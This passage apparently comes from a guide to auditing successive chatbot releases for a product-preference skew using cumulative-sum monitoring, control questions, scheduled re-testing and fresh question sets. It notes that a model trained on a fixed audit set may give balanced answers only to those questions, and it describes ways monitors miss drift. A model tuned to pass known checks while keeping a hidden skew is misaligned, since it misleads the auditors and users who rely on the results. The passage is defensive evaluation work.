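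These figures assume that the noise in one release is independent of the noise in the next. Successive models often share training data, so the same drift may persist for several releases and look like a skew. Running the same sum on each control question helps to detect this. If the preference for blue boxes also sets off the alarm, the auditor has probably found drift rather than a skew. An error in the reference model's score would also repeat in every row, so the auditor should use many more questions to measure that score than to measure the scores of later models.

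Thresholds may need to be set separately for each model family. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied cumulative-sum monitoring to changes within long conversations. Settings developed on GPT-4o-mini caught only 6 of 18 declines in a Llama model and 1 of 18 in a Gemma model. The monitoring also did badly when a decline began before the period used to define normal behaviour. It would have the same problem with a campaign that began before the reference model was trained.

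The auditor of a commercial chatbot may not know when there is a new release to test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes, found by checking 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit result can go out of date when a provider replaces a model but keeps its name, and that nothing in the result will show this. The auditor should therefore repeat the questions on a schedule as well as after each announced release.

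A fixed set of questions can become unreliable if a developer trains on it, since the model may then give balanced answers only to those questions. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. After an alarm, a fresh set of printer questions would show whether the shift extends beyond the original questions. The sum was last zero after release 4, so the auditor should look first at what changed in release 5. Comparing its base model with the previous release's would help show whether the skew came from pretraining or post-training.
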